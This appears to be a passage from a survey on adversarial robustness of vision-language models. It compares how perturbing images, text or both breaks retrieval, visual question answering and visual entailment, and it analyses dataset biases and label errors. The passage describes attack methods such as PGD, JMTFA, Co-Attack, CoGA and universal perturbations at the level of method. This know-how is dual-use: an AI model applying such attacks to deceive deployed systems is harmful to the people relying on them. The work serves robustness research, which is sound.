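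The weaker input also varies between newer models. In localization tests on four models, Weissl and colleagues found that some were vulnerable mainly through the text and others through both inputs. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares misleading words in the prompt, in speech and in the picture. On the WorldSense dataset, words in the prompt work best against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (76.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (46.6%), but words in the picture work best against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (49.8%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (56.7%). Openly inserting words is not a small perturbation, so these rates are weak evidence about sensitivity in the sense used for ALBEF or OFA. But they show that two models from the same family can differ in which input is easier to exploit.

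### Damage without an attacker

An attack exploits the worst change within its budget. Qiu and colleagues instead applied 17 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, snow and compression, and 16 kinds of text change, including typing errors, synonyms and rephrasing. Most came in five degrees of severity, for a total of 85 image conditions and 60 text conditions. They redid any text change that fell below a threshold of similarity in meaning, and dropped the example if 100 attempts failed. Their measure is the relative fall in a score,

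$$\text{MMI} = \frac{\text{score on clean data} - \text{score on damaged data}}{\text{score on clean data}}$$

For retrieval, the score is the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10 over both search directions, so the maximum is 600. ALBEF scores 577.7 on clean Flickr30K data. Its average score falls by 8.7% to 527.3 with image damage and by 4.5% to 551.5 with text damage.

Perturbing images lowers the score more than perturbing text in 12 of the 14 pairings of model and dataset. Both exceptions involve CLIP without fine-tuning on the test dataset. Its score falls by 6.5% for images and 7.8% for text on Flickr30K, and by 11.2% and 13.4% on MSCOCO. After fine-tuning, CLIP is more vulnerable to image perturbation, with falls of 8.3% for images and 5.9% for text on Flickr30K. As with TCL, changing the training changes which input is weaker, even though the task is the same.

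Qiu and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to image damage than to text damage. Their averages support this, but those averages depend on which kinds of damage they included. Zoom blur cuts ALBEF's Flickr30K score by 28%, whereas a change in brightness cuts it by 1%. On the text side, replacing characters cuts the score by 12.6%, while inserting punctuation has no effect and none of the five kinds of rephrasing cuts it by more than 1.5%. The six kinds of character error alone lower the score by an average of 10.4% on Flickr30K and 16.7% on MSCOCO, more than ALBEF's average falls for image damage (8.7% and 13.1%). Text errors may therefore be the greater risk for a search service whose users type in a hurry.

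For entailment and visual reasoning, zoom blur is again the most harmful type of image damage, and character errors do more harm than changes to words or sentences. Qiu and colleagues did not test question answering or damage to both inputs at once, so the benchmark is relevant to only part of the common summary.

### Joint rates against the independence figure

Joint perturbation does more damage than either single change in every row of the main table that includes it. How much more can be compared with what two independent chances would give. For ALBEF's image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K, the independence figure is

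$$1 - (1 - 0.101)(1 - 0.487) = 0.539$$

and the reported value is 64.8%, about 11 points higher. For ALBEF on entailment, the figure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3317)(1 - 0.4228) = 0.614$$

and the reported value is 52.7%, about 9 points lower. These two rows differ in the target of the attack as well as in the task. Matching the targets gives a fairer comparison:

| Target in ALBEF | Retrieval, expected | Retrieval, reported | Entailment, expected | Entailment, reported |
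|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders, summary vectors | 53.9% | 64.8% | 45.4% | 39.0% |
| Separate encoders, all vectors | 62.2% | 66.4% | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Multimodal encoder, summary vector | 31.4% | 35.9% | 60.3% | 50.9% |
| Multimodal encoder, all vectors | 63.1% | 65.7% | 61.4% | 52.7% |

The tasks still differ, with retrieval above the independence figure on every target and entailment below it on every target. TCL's entailment results are also below it on all four targets, by 4 to 9 points.

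The retrieval figures are probably falls in recall, but on this dataset those are close to success rates, because the best version of ALBEF gets only about 41 of the 1,000 image queries wrong before the attack. In the first row, the single changes lower recall by 101 and 487 queries, or 588 in total, and the joint change lowers it by 648. A fall in recall is the number of queries an attack breaks minus the number it happens to correct. The single changes could therefore account for the whole joint fall only if they had corrected at least 60 queries between them, out of a possible 82. Attacks that do so much harm are unlikely to correct that many, so some queries almost certainly fail only when both inputs change.

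Extra attempts can't explain this, because Zhang and colleagues applied one combined change. A plausible reason is that both changes reduce the match between the same image and caption. Either reduction alone may be too small to move the right caption from first place, while the two together are enough. The effect is less clear on the other targets. When the target is all the vectors, in either the separate encoders or the multimodal encoder, the joint fall is no larger than the sum of the single falls, and changing the image alone causes about 90% of the joint fall.

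A shortfall in entailment may arise because the two changes tend to break the same fragile examples, so it does not show that they interfere with each other. The joint gain for ALBEF is still 8 to 12 points, depending on the target.

Yin and colleagues' joint attack tries each input alone first, so it cannot do worse than their single-input attacks. Its having the highest success rate in every row is therefore not evidence that the inputs reinforce each other. In their tests, Co-Attack, a method by Zhang and colleagues that always changes both inputs, did worse than Yin and colleagues' image-only attack in all 13 pairings.

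Yin and colleagues used the same procedure on both of OFA's tasks, so the sizes of the gains are still comparable. In OFA, the only model that allows this comparison, joint perturbation strengthens the attack more on question answering than on entailment. The joint rate is 24.8 points higher than the image-only rate for question answering and 12.6 points higher for entailment. It exceeds the sum of the single rates by 14.6 points for question answering but by only 2.1 for entailment.

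### How the common summary fares

In visual question answering, small changes to the image usually break more answers than small changes to the text. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, changing one word broke between 10% and 21% of the answers that the four models first got right, and changing only the image broke more in every model. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, changing the text broke more answers than changing the image only in LXMERT, when up to three words could change. These results differ from the common summary, which describes question answering as the task that breaks under text changes alone. That summary may come partly from studies of reliance, in which removing the question often lowers accuracy more than removing the image.

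Changing only the image can make entailment fail in the models tested. The rates in the main table understate the damage because they come from attacks on internal vectors. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the entailment label directly, changing only the image and keeping the same budget of 2/255. This attack succeeded on 77.3% of examples for ALBEF and 72.5% for TCL, up from 42.3% and 32.9%. Combining the image change with an independently chosen word change did worse than the image change alone, at 70.6% and 66.5%, and the coordinated changes of Co-Attack added only 2 to 4 points.

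Retrieval fits the summary more closely. Changing one word does limited damage, perturbing both inputs does more than perturbing either alone, and some queries appear to fail only when both are perturbed. But an attack can do large damage without changing the text. Perturbing only the image lowers ALBEF's R@1 on Flickr30K by 48.7 points, and by 59 to 60 points when the attack targets all the vectors.

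There is also evidence that the same weakness can affect several tasks. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that joint perturbations computed for retrieval on CLIP, an aligned model, succeeded 39.1% of the time when applied unchanged to entailment on ALBEF, a fused model. This suggests that much of the vulnerability lies in how the encoders represent images and words, before the model does anything specific to the task. If the weak input were a property of the task, perturbations designed for retrieval should lose most of their effect on entailment.

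## Visual question answering: what the question decides and what the image decides

Attack results mostly suggest otherwise, but there is a reasonable argument for expecting visual question answering to be the task that breaks under text changes, because the question and the image contribute different information. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) note in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that a question specifies both what to look for in the image and what kind of answer to give. For example, "What color is the plate?" directs the model to the plate and limits the answer to names of colours, so the image is needed only to determine which colour.

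In terms of probabilities, let *a* be an answer, *c* its type (a colour, say, or a number), *v* the image and *t* the question. If every answer belongs to one type, then

$$P(a \mid v, t) = P(c \mid v, t) \times P(a \mid c, v, t)$$

The argument is that the image hardly affects the first factor, *P*(*c* | *v*, *t*), which is therefore close to *P*(*c* | *t*). Changing the text can then alter both factors, while changing the image mostly alters the second.

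A model shown a photograph of a brown dog and asked "What colour is the dog?" should answer "brown". Replacing "colour" with "breed" changes the type of answer, so "labrador" is now correct and the model hasn't failed. To show a failure, the new word must keep the question's meaning and still mislead the model. "What shade is the dog?" also asks for a colour, but a model that interprets "shade" as shadow might answer "tree".

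Image noise tends to cause wrong answers of the same type as the correct one. Suppose that, for a photograph of a white plate, a model gives "white" a score of 4.0, "yellow" 3.2 and "two" −5. Noise that lowers the score for "white" by 0.5 and raises the score for "yellow" by 0.5 makes the model answer "yellow". The noise would have to close a gap of 9 to make the model answer "two".

In this example the question determines far more of the answer than the image does, but the image is still easy to exploit because a small shift is enough to change the colour. The argument shows where each input affects the answer, but not that the input with more influence is easier to disturb.

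### Guessing from the question

Training data also let a model guess an answer without looking at the image. Goyal and colleagues found that in the first VQA dataset, "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts "Do you see a" scores 87%. These patterns arise partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture without one.

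These regularities are called language priors, and researchers usually measure them by training a model on the questions alone. The table compares one such model with two that also use the image: a simple baseline that combines image and question vectors, and MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge. The first three columns of accuracies come from Goyal and colleagues and the last from Agrawal and colleagues.

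| Model | Trained and tested on original VQA | Trained on original, tested on VQAv2 | Trained and tested on VQAv2 | Trained and tested on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Simple image and question model | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

On the original data, the question-only model reaches 80% of MCB's accuracy. VQAv2 was meant to remove this advantage by pairing similar photographs that call for different answers to the same question, but the question-only model loses only about five points when trained and tested on it. The balancing is incomplete. Workers chose each partner photograph from the 24 images most similar to the original, and for 22% of questions they found no suitable one. "What color is the banana?" is a typical example, because nearly all the bananas are yellow. For about 9% of questions,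 the new photograph had the same majority answer as the original.

The pairs also show how often a different photograph changes a model's answer. Goyal and colleagues tested HieCoAtt, a model that uses attention to select relevant words and image regions. After training on the original data, it gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs. After training on balanced data, it still did so in 49.4% and got both right in only 17.7%. Some identical answers were correct because of the 9% mentioned above, but in many pairs the model's answer stayed the same even though a person had chosen the second photograph to change the correct answer.

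VQA-CP is a harder test. Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions, grouped them by opening words and answer, and placed each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If questions that begin "What color is the" and have the answer "white" are in the training data, none are in the test data. The training questions contain 99% of the content words in the VQA-CP v2 test questions, but MCB's accuracy still falls to 36.3%, from 59.7% on VQAv2 in the researchers' own run.

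That fall shows that MCB had learned the priors, but it overstates how much they harm the model in ordinary use. VQA-CP makes the usual answer wrong almost every time, so a model that makes sensible use of answer frequencies does worse than one that ignores them. The simplest rule, which always gives the most common training answer for the question type, drops from 32.1% to 8.8%, and it scores above zero only because annotators sometimes disagree.

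Agrawal and colleagues also built a model, GVQA, that handles the two roles of the question separately. One part receives the question without its opening words, finds the relevant area of the picture and lists what it recognises there. Another part receives the full question and predicts a group of plausible answers. A final part combines the two outputs. GVQA clearly outperforms SAN, the network it builds on, on VQA-CP, which supports the view that ordinary models fail to distinguish plausible answers from visible ones.

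### The same question in other words

Language priors show how much a model relies on the question. Testing whether the model is also sensitive to the question's wording requires changing the question while keeping its answer. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) collected three human rephrasings for each of 40,504 VQAv2 questions. A second group of people checked that each rephrasing was grammatical and had the same answer as the original. Workers rewrote the 1,320 rephrasings, out of 121,512, that failed this check. This procedure guards against changes of meaning much better than the similarity thresholds used in word attacks.

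Models still lost accuracy. MUTAN, one of the four that Shah and colleagues tested, scored 59.1% on the original questions and 46.9% on the rephrasings. To measure consistency, they defined a consensus score over the four wordings of each question:

$$CS(k) = \frac{\text{sets of } k \text{ wordings that the model answers correctly throughout}}{\text{all sets of } k \text{ wordings}}$$

They then averaged it over all questions. An answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten annotators gave it, a much more lenient rule than the one Yin and colleagues use for attacks.

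A low *CS*(4) can mean that the model is inconsistent or just that it is often wrong. Dividing by *CS*(1) separates the two, because *CS*(4)/*CS*(1) is the chance that the model gets all four wordings right, given that it gets one randomly chosen wording right. One minus this ratio resembles an attack success rate with three attempts, and one minus *CS*(2)/*CS*(1) resembles the rate with a single attempt. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports the consensus scores needed to calculate these ratios for BAN, the strongest model in Shah and colleagues' study, and for UNITER, a later fused model pre-trained on image-text pairs.

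| Model | Fails on one other wording | Fails on at least one of three other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, trained for consistency | 13.4% | 26.7% |
| UNITER, base size | 10.3% | 21.0% |
| UNITER, large size | 8.7% | 18.2% |

Nobody chose these wordings to mislead a model, yet the failure rates are similar to the 10% to 21% that Yin and colleagues got by attacking one word. The match may be a coincidence, because the models and the rules for a correct answer differ. But the sensitivity to text is not just a result of attacks that change the question's meaning.

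The BAN model in the table was trained with a method from Shah and colleagues. A second network generates a new question from the picture and the model's answer, and the model has to give the same answer to that question. For Pythia, the 2018 challenge winner, this method raised *CS*(4) from 39.5% to 44.3%, but accuracy on the rephrasings rose only from 54.2% to 55.7%.

Large-scale pre-training improved robustness to rewording more than consistency training did. Base-size UNITER answers 64.6% of the rephrased questions correctly, eight percentage points more than BAN with consistency training. *A Closer Look* attributes this to the variety of text in the pre-training data. UNITER also does better on CV-VQA, which edits the image to remove one of the objects the model is asked to count. Its rate of inconsistent answers is 40.7%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier model.

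Pre-training did much less to reduce reliance on the priors. Base-size UNITER scores 72.7% on VQAv2 and 46.9% on VQA-CP v2, a gap of about 26 points, compared with 23 for MCB. The best VQA-CP v2 result in *A Closer Look*, 69.5%, comes from MUTANT, which adds many specially designed image-question pairs to the training data, so it is weak evidence about models in general. Models that generate text also have answer biases. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) reports that correcting them raises the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 75.8% to 88.2% on 957 examples from GQA, another question-answering dataset.

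### Does text weigh more once the inputs combine?

Guan and colleagues conclude from adversarial attacks that text has a large influence on how fused models combine their inputs, and they argue that dual-stream models rely more on text than single-stream models do. Single-stream models, such as ViLT and VisualBERT, put words and image pieces into one sequence and process them together. Dual-stream models, such as LXMERT and VLE, process each input separately before cross-attention connects them.

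The Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack (JMTFA) has white-box access to the model. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive values and combines them across layers to get a relevance score for every word and every piece of the image. The image attack takes 40 PGD steps against the most relevant image features. The text attack replaces the most relevant words with candidates from BERT, and the joint attack perturbs both inputs in these ways.

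The results below are for 5,000 VQAv2 questions with up to three words replaced. The pixel budget is 8/255, except for VLE, where it is 14/255. The independence figures are calculated from the image-only and text-only rates.

| Model | Design | Image-only | Text-only | Expected under independence | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | Single-stream | 58.0% | 51.0% | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| VisualBERT | Single-stream | 53.4% | 37.7% | 71.0% | 76.5% |
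| LXMERT | Dual-stream | 55.5% | 59.5% | 82.0% | 84.1% |
| VLE | Dual-stream | 68.1% | 66.5% | 89.3% | 88.3% |

At these budgets, the image is the weaker input in three of the four models. The paper's prose gives a different impression, partly because it mistakenly describes VLE's 80.5% as the result of a text attack, when the table lists it as a joint rate at a smaller pixel budget. Another table in the paper gives LXMERT's joint rate as 80.2% instead of 84.1%, and the lower rate would be slightly below the independence figure.

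The comparison between designs is better supported. With three words replaced, text attacks succeed more often on both dual-stream models than on either single-stream model. At a common pixel budget of 8/255, image-only attacks succeed at similar rates on all four models, from 52.8% to 58.0%, so the designs differ mainly on the text side. VLE's image-only rate at that budget is 52.8%, which makes text its weaker input too. But the pattern disappears when only one word is replaced, with VisualBERT failing on 28.4% of examples and VLE on 26.5%. Two models of each design are also too few to rule out other causes, such as VLE using different image and text encoders from the other models.

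Even a consistent difference would show that dual-stream models are more sensitive to text, not that they rely on it more. The joint rates don't show greater reliance either, because they are within about six points of the rates expected if the image and text attacks succeeded independently. Most of the joint attack's success could therefore come from having two separate chances to fool the model, without any added weakness in how it combines the inputs.

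Guan and colleagues also tested visual spatial reasoning, in which the model judges whether a sentence about the positions of objects is true of a picture. The text looks weaker than the image in VisualBERT (32.0% against 26.9%) and much weaker in LXMERT (59.7% against 37.2%). But the image attack was not very good at this task. When they added a term to its loss that measures distance from the correct label, the joint success rate rose from 53–59% to 86–92%. They give no image-only rates for the improved attack, so the text may look weaker because the original image attack was poor.

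*Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) also reports high success rates for joint attacks on question answering. The method trains a substitute model to embed an image and question close to the correct answer. The attack then changes the image and question together to push the two embeddings apart. It needs no gradients or outputs from the target model, which receives only the finished examples.

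For each position in the question, the text attack keeps a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusts them by gradient and then samples a new question from them, rather than testing words one at a time. Penalties discourage unnatural wording and changes of meaning, but any number of words may change. The pixel budget is 8/255. On 1,000 VQA examples that all the target models answered correctly, the attack succeeds on 94.3% for ViLT, 91.0% for BLIP and 80.4% for GIT, a model that pairs one image encoder with one text decoder. On visual reasoning with pairs of photographs, the rates are 73.3%, 58.5% and 54.5%.

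These results don't show which input is weaker, because Ramesh Babu and colleagues do not report testing their image change or their text change alone. The single-input rates they list for comparison come from Yin and colleagues, who used other attacks. Subtracting these from the new joint rates would mix the effect of changing both inputs with the effects of a different method, word limit and pixel budget. A success also means only that the target model's answer changed. Because the attack had no limit on replaced words and no people checked the new questions, some of them may have had different correct answers.

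### A strong prior beside a fragile image

In visual question answering, image-only attacks beat one-word changes on all four models that Yin and colleagues tested, which is better than one would expect from the argument about text. This result is compatible with the evidence on language priors, and a strong prior can make some image attacks easier.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each answer's score is the sum of a contribution from the question and one from the image. For "What colour is the banana?", the question adds 3 points to "yellow" and none to "green", because most bananas in the training data were yellow. The image adds 4 points to the colour it shows. If the banana is yellow, "yellow" scores 7 and "green" scores 0, so an attacker has to close a gap of 7. If the banana is green, "green" scores 4 and "yellow" scores 3. The model answers correctly, but image noise that removes just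 over one point from "green" changes the answer to "yellow".

So a prior makes answers that agree with it harder to change by attacking the image, and other answers easier to change. If this happens in real models, image attacks should succeed most often on questions that a question-only model gets wrong. Researchers could check this by splitting attacked examples by whether a question-only model answers them correctly, then comparing attack success rates.

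The prior may matter less when the question leaves many answers equally plausible, as with the colour of a car. The model then has to use the image to choose among them, and a small perturbation can change its answer. Some of these changes, such as from "white" to "off-white", are barely errors. They are probably more common after image noise than after a change to the word that sets the answer type.

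An attack on the image can succeed even when the model normally makes little use of the image. HieCoAtt often gave the same answer for two different photographs. The small effects of individual pixels mostly cancel out between ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change the pixels so that these effects add up.

Often only one or two words in a question indicate the type of answer expected. Replacing "dog" with "hound" leaves "What colour", the model's main cue to that type, unchanged. Replacing "colour" with "breed" would change the type, but a similarity threshold should discourage such substitutions. This may be one reason that one-word attacks succeed so rarely in visual question answering, even though the answer depends heavily on the question.

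### Yes/no, number and open questions

The balance between question and image also depends on the type of answer. Goyal and colleagues report accuracy by answer type on the VQAv2 test data, and Agrawal and colleagues do the same for VQA-CP v2. "Other" covers all answers that are neither yes/no nor a number.

| Answer type | Always "yes", VQAv2 | Question only, VQAv2 | MCB, VQAv2 | MCB, VQA-CP v2 |
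|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 61.2% | 67.0% | 78.8% | 41.0% |
| Number | 0.4% | 31.6% | 38.3% | 12.0% |
| Other | 1.2% | 27.4% | 53.4% | 40.6% |

For number questions, the image adds less than seven points to the question-only score, which suggests that MCB was mostly guessing common numbers. For other open questions, it adds 26 points, about as much as the question alone adds over always answering "yes". Accuracy on these questions also drops least when the answer frequencies change in VQA-CP. The small gain for numbers reflects how poorly models of that time counted rather than a limit of the task. UNITER's better results on CV-VQA suggest that it uses the image more when counting.

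Yes/no questions look like the hardest to attack. After JMTFA's joint attack, accuracy on them is 28.3% for ViLT, 40.1% for VisualBERT and 23.0% for VLE, while none of these models stays above 3.5% on number, colour or other questions. Guan and colleagues therefore call yes/no the most challenging category for their attack. The LXMERT results can't be right as printed, because the overall accuracy of 12.6% is higher than the accuracy for every question type.

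That conclusion doesn't account for guessing. If an attack made a model answer at random, about half of its yes/no answers would still be correct, but almost none of its answers to open questions would be. Yes/no accuracy after the attack is below 50% in all three models, so the attack does more than make the answers random. The figures also omit the accuracy before the attack for each question type and cover only the joint attack, so they don't show whether the image or the text is the weaker input for any type of question.

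The idea that the text sets the answer type also explains little about yes/no questions. "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog dry?" have the same two possible answers, but the changed word alters the claim that the model has to check against the picture. GVQA therefore handles such questions separately, by extracting the concept in the question and verifying whether it is present. A model can fail on these questions by responding too little to a word as well as too much. VQA-LOL Supplement, one of the tests in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, includes questions that are close in meaning but have different answers. Base-size UNITER scores 50.0% on it, which is close to guessing. An attack success rate based on the original answer would miss this kind of failure, because it counts an unchanged answer as robust even when the new word should have changed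 it.

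## Visual entailment: one caption, three labels and two ways to break them

Visual entailment, like a yes/no question, asks a model to check a caption against a photograph, but it adds a third label for captions that the photograph leaves open. The label depends on how the two relate, so neither should determine it alone. In SNLI-VE the same photograph appears with captions of all three kinds, and Xie and colleagues point out that this removes any clue from the photograph alone. A model that misreads either input can get the label wrong, so an attacker can target either one.

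### One false detail against a whole true caption

A caption usually makes several claims at once. *Fine-Grained Visual Entailment* (2022) splits the caption into these claims and trains a model to label each one. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) does something similar with a prompt that also includes rules for combining the results. The caption's label is "contradiction" if the picture contradicts any important claim and "entailment" if it supports every important claim. All other captions are neutral by the definition of the task.

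This rule makes some errors easier to cause than others. One photograph in *e-SNLI-VE* came with the description "An Asian man kept company by his cat is cooking in his apartment." If the photograph shows all of this, the correct label for the caption "A man is cooking in an apartment with a cat" is entailment. An attacker has four chances to break that label, because the caption makes claims about the man, the cooking, the apartment and the cat. Noise that makes the man look like a woman should change the predicted label to contradiction. Noise that only makes the cat hard to recognise may change it to neutral, which is also an error.

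If the caption has "woman" instead of "man", the label is contradiction. To get the model to output "entailment", the attacker must make it classify the man as a woman without changing its judgements about the cooking, the apartment and the cat. If the caption is "A woman is sleeping on a beach with a dog", the attacker must change all four judgements.

Suppose that noise reverses the model's judgement of each claim with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others.

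| Caption | Correct label | What the error requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is cooking in an apartment with a cat | Entailment | At least one of four true claims fails | 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% |
| A woman is cooking in an apartment with a cat | Contradiction | The false claim passes and the three true ones still hold | 0.2 × 0.8³ = 10% |
| A woman is sleeping on a beach with a dog | Contradiction | All four false claims pass | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |

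The error in the first row is a loss of entailment, and in the other two it is a false entailment.

A trained model need not behave like this. ALBEF picks the label from a single summary vector without judging claims one at a time, and an attacker with gradients can push that vector towards "entailment" as directly as away from it. Experiments would have to show whether pushing towards "entailment" takes more noise. The asymmetry probably matters more for attackers who can't steer towards a chosen label and whose noise disturbs the claims roughly at random.

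The asymmetry also affects how often a word change alters the correct label. Most words that could replace "cooking" in a true caption would either contradict the photograph, as "sleeping" does, or claim more than it shows, as "frying" may. A false caption usually stays false after a random substitution and becomes true only if the new word fits the photograph, as when "person" replaces "woman". Text-only success rates are therefore likely to be more inflated when a test starts from entailment pairs than from contradiction pairs.

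### How SNLI-VE got its labels

SNLI, the text-only dataset behind SNLI-VE, starts from captions of Flickr30K photographs. For each caption, crowdworkers wrote new sentences that it entailed, contradicted or left open. Xie and colleagues kept these sentences and labels but replaced each caption with its photograph. They used only pairs on which a majority of the annotators agreed, and they divided the data again so that no photograph appeared in both training and testing. Because the conversion was automatic, each label still described how a sentence related to the caption, and nobody had checked it against the photograph.

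The correct label can often be predicted from the wording of the new sentences alone. Xie and colleagues trained a small network on only the sentences, and it chose the correct label for 66.7% of the test pairs, twice the rate of random guessing. Their best model with access to the photograph reached 71.2%. The caption-only network's accuracy was therefore 94% of the full model's, compared with 80% for the question-only model on the original VQA data. Crowdworkers who have to write many false sentences probably reuse similar words, which a network can learn.

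Later models gain more from the picture, though they may still rely heavily on the captions. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* reports 83.3% on e-SNLI-VE for a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2 11B Vision, a generative model. The model also explained its answers, and limiting its access to the image barely changed how similar those explanations were to human ones. That comparison measures the wording of the explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about the labels.

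This bias can distort an attack's success rate in both directions. Image-only attacks may seem weaker than they are, because a model that can no longer use the picture can still guess the label from the caption. A text attack may succeed just by removing a word that the guess depends on, in which case the result reveals little about how well the model compares captions with pictures.

The second problem is that some labels are wrong because the original captions left out details that the photographs show. If a caption doesn't mention where a crowd is standing, the sentence "The crowd is outdoors" is neutral with respect to the caption, even though the photograph may clearly show that it is true. About 31% of the neutral labels are wrong for this reason, while the error rate for the other two labels is below 1%.

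*e-SNLI-VE* describes a corrected version of the validation and test data, made by collecting three new labels for every neutral pair and dropping the roughly 5% of pairs that received three different labels. Of the original neutral pairs, about 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradiction and 17% became entailment. The 38% that changed is higher than the estimated error rate of 31%, so some of the new labels may be wrong too. In a sample of 150 corrected pairs, the researchers disagreed with 18 labels and attributed 12 of these to ambiguity. The task itself leaves room for disagreement. When three of the researchers labelled 100 pairs independently, all three agreed on only 54.

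Wrong labels can make a test count a corrected answer as a successful attack. Suppose the dataset marks "The crowd is outdoors" as neutral for a photograph of an outdoor crowd. A model that answers "entailment" is right, but the test counts it as wrong and excludes the pair from the success rate. If a model answers "neutral", the pair stays in the test, and if noise then changes the answer to "entailment", the attack counts as a success even though the new answer is right. Models may often give the faulty answer, because the training labels were not corrected. A third of the pairs are labelled neutral and 31% of those labels are wrong, so about one test pair in ten is affected.

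Correcting the labels also changes the validation and test data from equal thirds to 39% entailment, 20% neutral and 41% contradiction. An attack that breaks 60% of neutral pairs and 30% of the others would have an overall success rate of 40% on the original data and 36% on the corrected data. Success rates from the two versions can therefore be compared only label by label.

### What a test on entailment pairs leaves out

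Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs labelled entailment. This avoids nearly all the label errors, so their rates are cleaner than those from a test on the whole dataset. But it limits them to attacks in one direction, which should be the easier one, and makes inflated text-only rates more likely.

The choice also hides any general drift towards one label. If a model answered "contradiction" whenever an image contained adversarial noise, the attack would always succeed on entailment pairs, never on contradiction pairs, and two thirds of the time on an even mix of all three labels. A high success rate on entailment pairs could therefore come from noise that makes the model misread particular details, or from noise that pushes every pair towards the same answer.

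The caption-only network helps to rule out the explanation that the attack merely hides the picture. It gets 64.8% of entailment pairs right and 35.2% wrong. Suppose ALBEF labels 80% of entailment pairs correctly before the attack and, without a usable picture, guesses from the caption as well as the network does. Hiding the picture could then break at most 35.2/80, or 44%, of the pairs it had right. Zhang and colleagues broke 77.3% by attacking the label through the image, far more than this limit, so their noise probably gives the model false evidence. They broke 42.3% by attacking internal vectors, which loss of the picture alone could explain.

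The other attack studies also don't show how often a contradiction became an entailment. Yin and colleagues give one success rate for the whole of SNLI-VE, and the two later studies discussed below don't separate their results by label either. Measuring this would require counting which labels the model gave after the attack for each original label, separately for image-only, text-only and joint perturbation. These errors matter in practice because someone who uses entailment to check claims against photographs may lose more by accepting a false caption than by rejecting a true one.

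### Universal noise and attacks through the encoders

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every example. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a universal perturbation, which consists of one noise pattern for all images and one substitute word for all captions. Its method, C-PGC, trains a generator network to push the embeddings of matching images and texts apart and to pull mismatched ones together. The noise can change each pixel value by up to 12/255. The substitute word replaces whichever word affects the caption's embedding most.

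On SNLI-VE, C-PGC lowers the accuracy of ALBEF and TCL by nearly 20% on average, including in tests where a perturbation made on one model is used against the other. Fang and colleagues say they include these results only for completeness and reference, because the dataset has so many annotation errors. The universal word probably also makes many true captions false, so some answers counted as errors may be correct for the altered captions. The result suggests that an attacker can harm entailment without knowing the image or caption in advance, but it covers only joint perturbation and so can't show which input is weaker.

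Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has the model's image and text encoders but not the part that combines their outputs. This is realistic when a company builds a private system on public encoders. Their attack, *CoGA*, first alters the image, within a pixel budget of 8/255, so that its embedding moves away from those of the original image and the caption. It then uses the altered image to choose which words to replace. It picks the final caption from at least ten candidates, some of which change more than one word.

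The table gives their attack success rates on SNLI-VE. SSP and DR are older image attacks that disturb a network's internal features.

| Attack | Input changed | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Text | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| PGD | Image | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| SSP | Image | 18.7% | 12.2% |
| DR | Image | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Co-Attack | Both | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| CoGA | Both | 36.5% | 26.5% |

Judged by the best attack on each input, the image is the weaker input in ALBEF and the text is weaker in TCL. Zhang and colleagues found the same split with different attacks and budgets, which makes it more likely that the difference lies in the models. However, the margins are small, and using the older DR attack instead would make text look weaker in both models.

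CoGA's lead over the single-input attacks is harder to interpret. On ALBEF, its 36.5% success rate exceeds the sum of the best image-only and text-only rates, but those rates come from other methods, and CoGA can change more than one word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger candidate set raises the success rate partly by including captions that depart from the original meaning.

Wu and colleagues' examples show how hard it is to keep the meaning fixed in this task. One replaces "walking" with "wandering" in a caption about men in suits in a park, and the label changes from entailment to contradiction. Contradiction looks wrong, but neutral might be defensible, because it is less certain that the men are wandering than that they are walking. Another example replaces "angry" with "sad" in a caption about a dark-haired boy, and the model still predicts entailment. They count this as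 a failed attack, but if the boy is angry, the model has arguably made a mistake that the success rate doesn't count.

These attacks all target models from 2022 or earlier. Wu and colleagues say that CoGA is less effective on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two early models built on large language models, but they give no figures and don't say which tasks they tried. None of the studies discussed here includes an attack on entailment in a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may well exist. The newer work on entailment is about accuracy and prompting.

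Prompting could change what an attacker has to do. If a model follows the instructions in *Atomic Visual Entailment* and labels each claim before combining the results, one misread detail would be enough to reject a true caption, as in the worked example, while a thoroughly false caption would need several misreadings to pass. This prediction fails if the model picks the final label first and then chooses the claim labels to match.

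### Must both inputs change?

Wu and colleagues state the common summary almost word for word. They conclude that text-only attacks are particularly effective on question answering, whereas entailment and retrieval require balanced reasoning across both inputs, so perturbing one is often not enough. Their question-answering results for ALBEF fit this conclusion. Changing words succeeds on 60.3% of examples, compared with 49.7% for the best image-only attack, although Yin and colleagues found the reverse on their four models. The low success rates of single-input attacks on entailment in the table also seem to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion.

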